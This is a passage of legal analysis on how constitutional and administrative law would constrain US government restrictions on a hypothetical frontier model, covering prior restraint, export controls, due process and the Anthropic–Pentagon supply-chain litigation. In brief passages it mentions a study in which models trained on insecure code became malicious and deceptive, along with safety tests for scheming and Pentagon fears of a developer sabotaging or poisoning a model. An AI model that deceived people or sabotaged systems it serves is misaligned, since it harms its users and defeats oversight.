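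Maryland's film censors had no deadline for their decisions. If they rejected a film, the cinema had to sue and could not show the film during the case. In the only reported case with a known timetable, the first ruling took four months and the final one took six. The justices said that because a censor's business is to censor, a censor may be less sensitive to free speech than a judge. They noted that Maryland's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported case.

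Under *Freedman*, censors must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Within a short, fixed period, they must either grant the licence or go to court themselves. Until a judge rules, they can only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed time that a court reasonably needs, and the final ruling must come promptly. The justices pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model, which required the judge to rule within two days of the hearing.

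The justices did not say how many days would be acceptable for films. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days, the time a Chicago film ordinance allowed officials before they had to go to court, was too long. Maryland rewrote its law to put the burden of proof on the board and provide for a prompt court decision, according to a later opinion by a Supreme Court justice who opposed all film censorship.

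The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, has some of these safeguards. But the Secretary never has to go to court, and the company generally can't sue until a final order replaces the provisional one. If judges applied *Freedman* in full, they would probably hold those parts of the bill unconstitutional.

However, judges might not apply it in full. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large park events without *Freedman*'s safeguards, because officials did not consider what people planned to say. The city needed only clear standards and a way for people to challenge refusals in court. The government therefore has a second reason to want judges to treat a rule about Heron as content-neutral.

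Courts have not settled whether export licensing must meet *Freedman*'s requirements. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein and held that encryption licensing lacked the necessary safeguards, but the court later withdrew the panel's opinion. In the Second Circuit's *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), a law firm that wanted to use publicly available technical data in talks and teaching materials challenged the arms export rules, which let the State Department refuse a licence whenever it thinks that "advisable". The trial court refused to suspend the licensing rules while the case continued, because doing so could seriously harm national security. The appeals court then found that the firm's plans did not require a licence, so it dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

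### How far courts trust the government on national security

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American human rights group wanted to teach peaceful ways of resolving disputes to the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers. Both were on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations, and a statute made it a crime to give such groups training or expert advice. The Supreme Court recognised that the statute applied because of what the teachers would say, so it used a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. It still upheld the statute, six to three, reasoning that even peaceful training could free the groups' resources for violence or help them use negotiations to buy time. It did not require the government to prove that any particular lesson would lead to an attack.

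This would help officials who want to restrict Heron, because most of the harm they fear has not happened yet. Mark and Scher make the comparison for open-weight models, whose publication could give terrorists a resource they would otherwise lack. But the Court stressed that Americans could still speak and write about these groups independently, since the statute covered only work done for them or in coordination with them. Posting Heron's weights publicly is more like independent publication than like training a terrorist group. *Humanitarian Law Project* is therefore a better precedent for an order that forbids the company to serve a named hostile organisation than for a ban on posting the weights.

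The *TikTok* case concerned a statute that required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it by 19 January 2025 or stop operating it in the United States. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the statute. The Supreme Court upheld it under intermediate scrutiny two days before the deadline. Congress feared that China could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users, a concern unrelated to the content of their videos. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The justices answered that they owed the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect, and that Congress could address one app without addressing every app that collects data.

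The government had also worried that China might secretly change which videos Americans see. The justices did not decide whether that reason was content-based, because they concluded that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. They also said that the ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

Heron's company would emphasise how much work came before the *TikTok* ruling. Officials had negotiated with TikTok for years, and both houses of Congress had passed the law by large majorities. By contrast, Commerce sent its June letter to Anthropic about a day after Amazon's call and, as Just Security noted, gave no public reasons. Judges may well defer less to a decision like that, particularly if the government explains it only after somebody sues.

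Secret evidence could cause another problem. The government gave the Supreme Court classified material about TikTok, but the justices ruled on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, because people usually have a right to see the evidence against them so they can show it is wrong. If the government defended a restriction on Heron with results from the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, the company would demand to see them. Customers who sued would have even more trouble seeing them.

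Foreigners abroad have little constitutional protection. The Court repeated in *TikTok* that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the amendment did not protect anything ByteDance expressed in China. But an American company may have a right to speak to foreigners. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, American teachers wanted to address foreign groups, and the Court fully considered their claim before rejecting it.

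### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher apply these cases to their two policies, licensing models and classifying AI research. They think licensing would be much easier to defend, because safety tests check for dangerous behavior, such as scheming or help with weapons, rather than unwelcome opinions. Their example of real censorship is the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests.

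Their paper also includes a good objection to this view, which is that nobody fully understands how training changes a model. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. If the company trained Heron to pass a hacking test, it might also change how Heron discussed subjects that officials never meant to restrict. Mark and Scher accept that judges may treat some tests as content-based, especially those for biological weapons, because a filter has to recognise dangerous text. They advise lawmakers to plan for strict scrutiny and define the risks precisely, perhaps borrowing from the companies' own safety policies.

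The burden of proof is also a difficulty. Mark and Scher take drug approval as one of their models, which requires a company to show that its drug is safe before selling it, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government. Congress could probably copy drug approval only if judges treated the scheme as content-neutral or decided that it did not regulate speech.

Classifying research would be much harder to defend. Officials would be forbidding engineers to publish their own ideas, so Mark and Scher expect judges to demand hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. AI agents have since broken into real computer systems, but those incidents were not comparable to a hydrogen bomb. Any harm from publishing a new training method would also be indirect, because somebody would have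 to train a model with it and then misuse the model. A note accompanying *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a later version of the paper, calls the analysis a starting point, partly because the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise.

SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* argues that the government has already restrained speech without any new statute. SpeechMap measures which requests AI models refuse, and its essay (drafted with help from Fable 5) concerns the filters Anthropic added before the model's return on 1 July. Anthropic could have loosened its original filters at any time, but the essay argues that it cannot loosen the new ones without risking another shutdown, because Commerce reviewed and approved them. The essay therefore considers the new filters to be regulation in effect. It compares this to the old licensing of printing presses, which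 left people free to speak but controlled the machine they needed to reach many readers.

There is not much evidence yet that the filters have restricted speech. SpeechMap's early tests of the returned model found changes in only a small fraction of its responses. People can also write about computer security without Fable 5, or ask another model for help. The essay's complaint about procedure is stronger. Commerce and Anthropic negotiated in private, with no published standard and no judge, so a user cannot tell which refusals Anthropic chose and which the government wanted. If a court treated the arrangement as a licensing scheme for speech, it would have none of *Freedman*'s safeguards. (Whether the government may put this kind of pressure on a company is a matter for the next section.)

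### A ban on publishing weights above a capability threshold

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to publish the weights of a model that scores above a set level on a hacking test, and Heron scores above that level. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue in *Securing the Weights* that spreading weights is conduct, not speech. If judges agree, the government needs only a rational reason for the ban and will almost certainly win. If they agree with Paradis that rules aimed at language models call for strict scrutiny, the government will probably lose unless it can show that no milder rule would work. They could also apply the intermediate *O'Brien* test.

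Under *O'Brien*, the government would easily show that preventing attacks on hospitals is important. It would have more trouble showing that the ban helps, since attackers can download Chinese models. Officials would reply that those models are some months behind, which gives defenders time to repair software. The case would depend heavily on how much Heron adds to what anyone can already download. Judges would also consider how easily users could remove Heron's safeguards and what researchers would lose without the weights.

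Congress could improve a ban's chances in court by having it end automatically once the weights of a comparable model are public. A threshold based on whether a model can carry out complete attacks would be legally safer than one based on whether it can explain them, because judges could more easily see it as a rule about what the model does. Congress could also let universities have copies under security conditions, which would partly address the civil society groups' concern, quoted by Lawfare, about "scientific dialogue".

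Even then, the ban would be a prior restraint, and a developer might dispute its model's score. To be safe under *Freedman*, the statute should require the government to go to court within a few weeks and prove that the model is above the threshold.

### A ban on API access by foreign nationals

Suppose Commerce instead bars Heron's company from letting any foreign national use the model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The customer in Lyon has no First Amendment claim, so the challenge would have to come from users in the United States or, if Heron's answers count as the company's speech, from the company.

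The government would call the ban content-neutral because it depends on a user's nationality, not on what the user asks. But in *TikTok*, the justices considered the law neutral partly because TikTok could not escape it by changing its content. Anthropic, by contrast, got its restrictions lifted partly by building a filter that changed what Fable 5 would produce. Heron's company could therefore argue that officials were really objecting to certain answers. The government's best reply is that it was objecting to working attack code, which harms computers regardless of what it communicates to a reader.

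Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it excluded every foreigner. If it argued that Heron's filters were unreliable, the justification Rozenshtein suggested for the June order, the most important evidence would be tests of those filters. The company would also ask whether officials had considered milder options, such as blocking certain tasks or countries. The justices noted in *TikTok* that the government had not ignored milder approaches already known to work.

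Unequal treatment, which EFF complained of in June, would also weaken the government's case. The Supreme Court has said that singling out one kind of speaker without a persuasive reason raises doubts about the government's real aim. Congressional Research Service (2026), which reviews cases on state laws for online platforms, describes how the choice of which platforms to cover can affect the level of scrutiny courts apply.

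A better order would cover every model above the same measured level and name the countries or military organisations that worry officials. It would exempt foreign employees whom the company can identify. Unless the danger was immediate, it would also give the company time to set up nationality checks so that Americans kept their access. This would be closer to the statute in *Humanitarian Law Project*, which forbade help to particular hostile groups. The order would not by itself stop an intelligence officer posing as a customer in Lyon. The government could require the company to check identities, but people who use Heron to read or write anonymously would then have their own objection.

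### A compulsory 30-day test before release

Finally, if Congress made the review under Executive Order 14409 compulsory, Heron's company would have to give officials access for 30 days before release. What the government would have to prove depends on whether the company also had to pass the review.

If the company may release Heron after 30 days whatever the results, the statute only causes a delay. The government would have to show that the tests find real dangers, that someone can put the findings to use, and that officials need the full 30 days. A month's delay can ruin a news story, but companies usually plan model releases well in advance. In *Freedman*, the justices similarly suggested that a cinema could submit a film early enough to get a final decision before opening night. Heron's company could also submit a nearly finished model early, as long as officials did not restart the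 30 days after every small change.

If Heron does need a passing result, the statute creates a licensing scheme and the company will invoke *Freedman*. The government would have to show either that the scheme has the necessary safeguards or that the test is neutral enough for *Thomas* to apply. A test that measures how often Heron breaks into simulated networks has little to do with the views it expresses. If the testers also scored its answers about politics, the government would probably fail to show that the test is neutral. A judge would have to see the test to decide whether it is neutral, which is another difficulty with a classified benchmark.

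Congress should also be careful about requiring the company to write reports. Lawfare explains that courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that require specific statements, because those laws dictate the content of speech, although courts are more lenient in some commercial settings. Requiring the company to let officials run tests avoids most of this problem. If Congress also wants a written risk assessment, a requirement to report test results and other facts would be easier to defend in court than a requirement to give the company's opinion of how dangerous Heron is.

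If the company gave Heron to the government on 1 March, a careful statute might let it release the model on 31 March unless the government had asked a judge to stop it. The judge would have to rule within two weeks, and the government would have to prove that Heron met a published definition of a dangerous model. The company's lawyers would see the test results even if the test questions stayed secret from the public. Two weeks is short for a dispute about what a model can do, and officials might not like having to prove their case so quickly. A statute could avoid the dispute by leaving the company free to release Heron after the review, as Senator Mark Warner's bill would, but the government would then need another legal power to stop a model that the tests had shown to be dangerous.

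## Limits on executive power: delegation, due process, retaliation and pressure

A company that wants to release Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, can challenge a restriction even if a court decides that Heron is not speech. It can argue that Congress never gave officials the power they used, that officials acted without giving reasons or letting the company respond, or that they were punishing it for criticising them. If officials only asked it to wait, it can argue that the request was really a threat. Anthropic made several of these arguments against the Pentagon in 2026, and two federal courts reached opposite results within a month.

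### Whether Congress granted the power

For forty years, judges who found a statute ambiguous generally had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently for years. That would weaken Commerce's defense of an order like the one in June 2026, because BIS had long told cloud companies that letting foreigners use software on American servers was not an export. Those opinions were already public when Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

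*Loper Bright* still lets agencies make decisions that Congress expressly delegates to them. ECRA lets the executive choose which items to control, so a judge would probably not second-guess a finding that Heron's weights are dangerous. But the judge would decide independently whether answering a customer in Lyon is an export.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress, rather than just a plausible reading of the statute, when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance, particularly under an old statute that nobody had used that way before. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a rarely used part of a 1970 law to move the electricity industry away from coal.

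In 2026 the Court took a similarly strict view of IEEPA, the emergency statute behind most sanctions. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and put tariffs on imports from most of the world, relying on a phrase in IEEPA that lets the president "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February, six justices held that the phrase does not let the president tax imports. IEEPA never mentions tariffs, no earlier president had used it to impose them in the almost fifty years since it was enacted, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress.

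Only three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress usually intends to give presidents discretion. No majority has decided whether it applies there, so a lower court could rule either way in a case about AI exports.

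The tariff ruling would give little help to a sanctioned laboratory in Shenzhen, because IEEPA expressly lets the president block and prohibit transactions. It would be a greater obstacle if the Treasury cited the word "regulate" in IEEPA as authority to license every frontier model. An official who used the Defense Production Act, a supply statute, to take Heron off the market would face a similar obstacle.

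Export controls are a closer case. Congress wrote ECRA recently and told the executive to look for emerging technologies, so the novelty of AI is not suspicious in itself. A letter to one company, in force for 18 days, may also look too small to be a major question. Heron's company would reply that a judge should consider the power Commerce claims, not how long Commerce used it. If answering a foreigner's question is an export, Commerce could demand a licence for nearly all foreign use of American AI services. A court willing to apply the doctrine here would probably find that reply convincing.

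The company would gain little by arguing that Congress delegated too much power in ECRA. Congress only has to give the executive an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court kept to that lenient test in 2025 when it upheld a programme that subsidises rural phone and internet service.

### What ECRA keeps out of court

Most people who challenge a federal agency sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It lets judges cancel a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence. ECRA closes that route. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the APA's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review do not apply to what Commerce does under the statute. Heron's company therefore could not win just by showing that BIS had misread its test results. (The Court also based *Loper Bright* on the APA, so the government might argue that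 the ruling counts for less in an export case.)

The company can still bring constitutional claims, because courts read a statute as barring them only if Congress clearly says so. It can also claim that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but this is very hard to prove. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the company must show that Commerce went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute.

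The D.C. Circuit applied this rule in 2022 in a case brought by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. Commerce had put Esquel on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, and Esquel argued that ECRA does not allow listings for human rights reasons. The court refused to suspend the listing because Esquel had not shown that Commerce had broken a clear statutory command.

Suppose Commerce sends Heron's company a letter under section 4817, the emerging technology provision, without first identifying the technology through the required process. The company could show that Commerce had skipped a step. But section 4817 does not expressly forbid sending a letter before the process is complete, so a judge might prefer the company's reading of the statute and still rule against the company.

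The company also can't easily turn this into a constitutional claim by arguing that an official who exceeds a statute usurps the powers of Congress. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). According to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, the D.C. Circuit relied on *Dalton* to reject a challenge from organisations whose foreign aid money the Trump administration had withheld.

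If the company ignored the letter and the government prosecuted it, the company would get a fuller hearing on what counts as an export, because prosecutors would have to prove that an illegal export took place. Anthropic did not risk prosecution in June.

### Notice, reasons and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and it protects companies as well as people. Officials normally have to tell a company what they plan to do and why, and let it answer before the decision takes effect. Judges decide how much process is due by weighing what the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is without more safeguards, and how much those safeguards would burden the government.

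This duty applies to national security decisions too. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company rebut it. In August 2026 the court ruled similarly for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company" on a public list. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the first of the two Anthropic rulings, explains that the government can skip these steps only if it shows a particular need to hurry. For instance, officials can freeze a terrorist group's money without warning the group first.

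A working jailbreak on a public model could also justify acting quickly. If officials believe that attackers are using Heron now, they should not have to wait for a written reply. But the emergency largely ends once the company switches Heron off, and the government would then need another reason to withhold its evidence. In June, Anthropic had some hours of discussion with officials and, by its account, heard only verbal evidence before the letter arrived. The government could argue that those discussions counted as notice, and Anthropic could answer that it cannot rebut a report it has not seen.

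The company first needs an interest that the law protects, and it could point to its contracts with customers. The government would cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a tea importer's case in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That precedent helps the government with the contract of the customer in Lyon, but much less with the contracts of customers in Ohio who lose Heron because the company can't sort its users by nationality.

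The company could also base its claim on harm to its reputation. Courts look for "stigma-plus", meaning an official label together with the loss of a legal right; an insult from an official is not enough by itself. A 1971 case involved a Wisconsin law that let officials post a person's name as an excessive drinker and barred shops from selling that person alcohol. Hesai lost its good name and its eligibility for some government contracts. A public order that called Heron a threat to national security and forbade its sale would fit this pattern, whereas a confidential letter might harm the company's business just as much without creating public stigma.

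Customers are in a weaker position. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew their home's certification, even though they might have to move, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A court would probably rule the same way against a hospital that depended on Heron, and might have done so against Legion LegalTech if it had made this argument over the June order.

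The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The company would have a good claim if officials seized Heron's weights to use themselves, but a weak one if they banned sales. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court let the government ban the sale of eagle feathers without paying traders who already owned some, partly because the traders could keep their feathers. The company could likewise keep using Heron. If Commerce restricted Heron but spared an equally capable rival, the company could also bring an equal protection claim, but it would usually fail if the government could give any rational explanation for the difference.

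### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. It cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month vetting and, in July 2025, gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade, among other uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

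On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and ordered that it be designated a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

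The supporting paperwork followed within days. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of them on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from Congress's worries around 2010 about tampered parts and malicious code in military systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to Lawfare, the government can potentially exclude a supplier from all federal contracts under FASCSA, but only from Defense Department contracts under § 3252. Challenges under FASCSA also go straight to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic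 Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). So on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and a second in a federal trial court in San Francisco, where it challenged the § 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

### The judgment for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The speech at issue in the retaliation claim was Amodei's, in essays, interviews and the public refusal, so she did not have to decide whether Claude or its answers are speech. Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without that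 speech.

The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found otherwise. The two restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Anthropic, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, so by their own reasoning, signing would not have removed the danger.

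Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin's judgment took this to mean public pressure, but it could just as naturally mean insisting on terms the Pentagon did not want. Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence that officials objected to public pressure, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

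Governments have more freedom to react to speech when they act as employers or customers. Lin held that this standard did not apply because an order forbidding private companies to deal with each other goes far beyond ending a contract. Lin also held that the government would have lost even if the standard had applied.

The due process claim shows why a chance to respond matters. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to undisputed evidence, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what the Pentagon asks it. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake if it had seen the memorandum first. The government later dropped this argument and said its real concern was a poisoned update. But the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, so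 there was time to hear from the company.

Lin also ruled that Hegseth had violated § 3252. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as referring to covert acts, not open bargaining over a contract. Hegseth had also not told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The regulations required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post. Unlike ECRA, § 3252 did not bar Anthropic from suing under the APA, so Lin could also find the designation arbitrary.

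The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with Anthropic. Justice Department lawyers had already told the court that defence contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Anthropic lost one claim outright, partly because of *Dalton*. It had argued that Trump exceeded the president's own powers. The judgment also does not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and the Pentagon can stop using Claude at any time under ordinary contracting rules.

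### The ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

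Much of the ruling concerns the words "manipulate" and "deny" in FASCSA, which defines a supply-chain risk partly as a risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic said that this means hostile acts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. They read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so Anthropic's motive did not matter.

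Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The majority also found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the act at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor is a risk whenever it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

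The majority's worry about the technology is serious, but it applies to every large model. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the model might not work as the government wants, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lawfare, which thought the designation unlawful, also accepted that Claude raises some real questions about reliability. All large models are black boxes, however, and in California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than the others in this respect. The remaining reasons for singling out Anthropic are its contract terms and its conduct.

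### Why the results differ

The statutes explain part of the difference. Section 3252 covers an adversary who may "subvert" a system, while FASCSA covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. A judge could consistently hold that an American company arguing openly about its contract meets the second definition but not the first. Lin also reviewed more, including an order to every federal agency and a ban on private dealings that the government would not defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

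The two courts' rulings on the constitutional claims are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day over the same dispute, so a wish to punish Anthropic for speaking would presumably have affected both. FASCSA normally gives a supplier notice and time to respond, but lets an agency postpone them when national security is urgent. The D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to act at once on that ground, while Lin found no emergency. The courts seem to have differed mainly in how much they deferred to the Pentagon. According to CCIA, the D.C. Circuit majority gave it "more deference" because the case involved national security judgments. Lin accepted that such judgments deserve deference, but thought the Pentagon could hardly have believed its own assessment, given that Michael was still close to a deal and the government soon wanted to work with Anthropic on its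 Mythos model.

Neither court has to follow the other. For now, the Pentagon can use FASCSA to keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, while Lin has entered judgment against the wider ban. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case. The prediction is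 based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample.

Both statutes concern what the government buys, so officials could not use either to keep Heron from the public. ECRA does not block constitutional claims, so a company could make the retaliation argument against an export control letter if it had evidence like Anthropic's. Companies would rarely have such evidence. Trump and Hegseth expressed their anger publicly, whereas Commerce could defend the June letter by pointing to Amazon's report of a jailbreak. The government punished Anthropic in February for restricting its model too much, but acted in June because it thought Anthropic had restricted one too little.

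### When a request is a threat

Officials may not need a statute to delay a release. If someone at the White House asks Heron's company to wait a month and it agrees, there is no order to challenge. But the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that officials can violate the First Amendment with an informal threat meant to suppress speech.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission was running a system of censorship even though it could not ban a book or fine anybody. The commission, which warned the public about books it considered unsuitable for young people, sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued.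 The Court rejected the state's argument that distributors were free to ignore the notices, because people do not lightly disregard thinly veiled threats from officials.

In the modern case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may still criticise and try to persuade. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Lin cited *Vullo* in August for the point that targeting a speaker's business relationships is one way for the government to attack speech.

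Suppose the White House asks Heron's company for a delay, much as it asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6. The OpenAI request looks like persuasion in that the offices that made it do not regulate companies, and no report describes an explicit threat. It looks more like coercion given that Commerce had cut off Anthropic's models about two weeks earlier and the commerce secretary had also spoken to OpenAI's chief executive. An office can coerce without the power to punish, as the Rhode Island commission did. A request made today would look more threatening still, because the head of BIS has told Congress that companies know about the bureau's "tools" for limiting the spread of models.

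The government can answer that the company agreed voluntarily. A delay gives Heron a free examination by people who know about attacks the company has never seen, and if something later goes wrong, the company can say that it checked. OpenAI was reportedly cooperating before Commerce acted against Anthropic. A frontier developer also has far better lawyers than a Rhode Island book distributor. If courts treated every agreement of this kind as coerced, officials would hesitate to warn companies about real dangers.

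This is a good reason not to presume coercion, but it doesn't show that a company feels free to refuse. Anthropic refused the government twice in 2026, once over its contract and once over Fable 5, and both times the government acted against it within about a day. Officials could make consent more believable by stating in writing that refusing will have no consequences, and by separating the people who ask for delays from those who issue export control letters.

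Another difficulty for the company is that *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect only speech. Neither case would help if officials wanted a delay so that hospitals could repair their software and a court treated releasing Heron as conduct. The company would then have to argue instead that officials were threatening to use a power they did not have.

A company that has agreed to wait is also unlikely to sue. The plaintiffs in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* were the publishers and the NRA, not the businesses that gave in to the pressure, so Heron's would-be users might sue instead. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users failed because they could not show that platforms had removed their posts under government pressure rather than under their own policies. Users of GPT-5.6 would have had better evidence, because OpenAI said publicly that it had changed its plans at the government's request.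 But the Supreme Court has never let anyone collect damages from a federal official for violating the First Amendment (Vullo worked for a state), so the users would have wanted a court order ending the delay, and they would have had only 13 days to get one.
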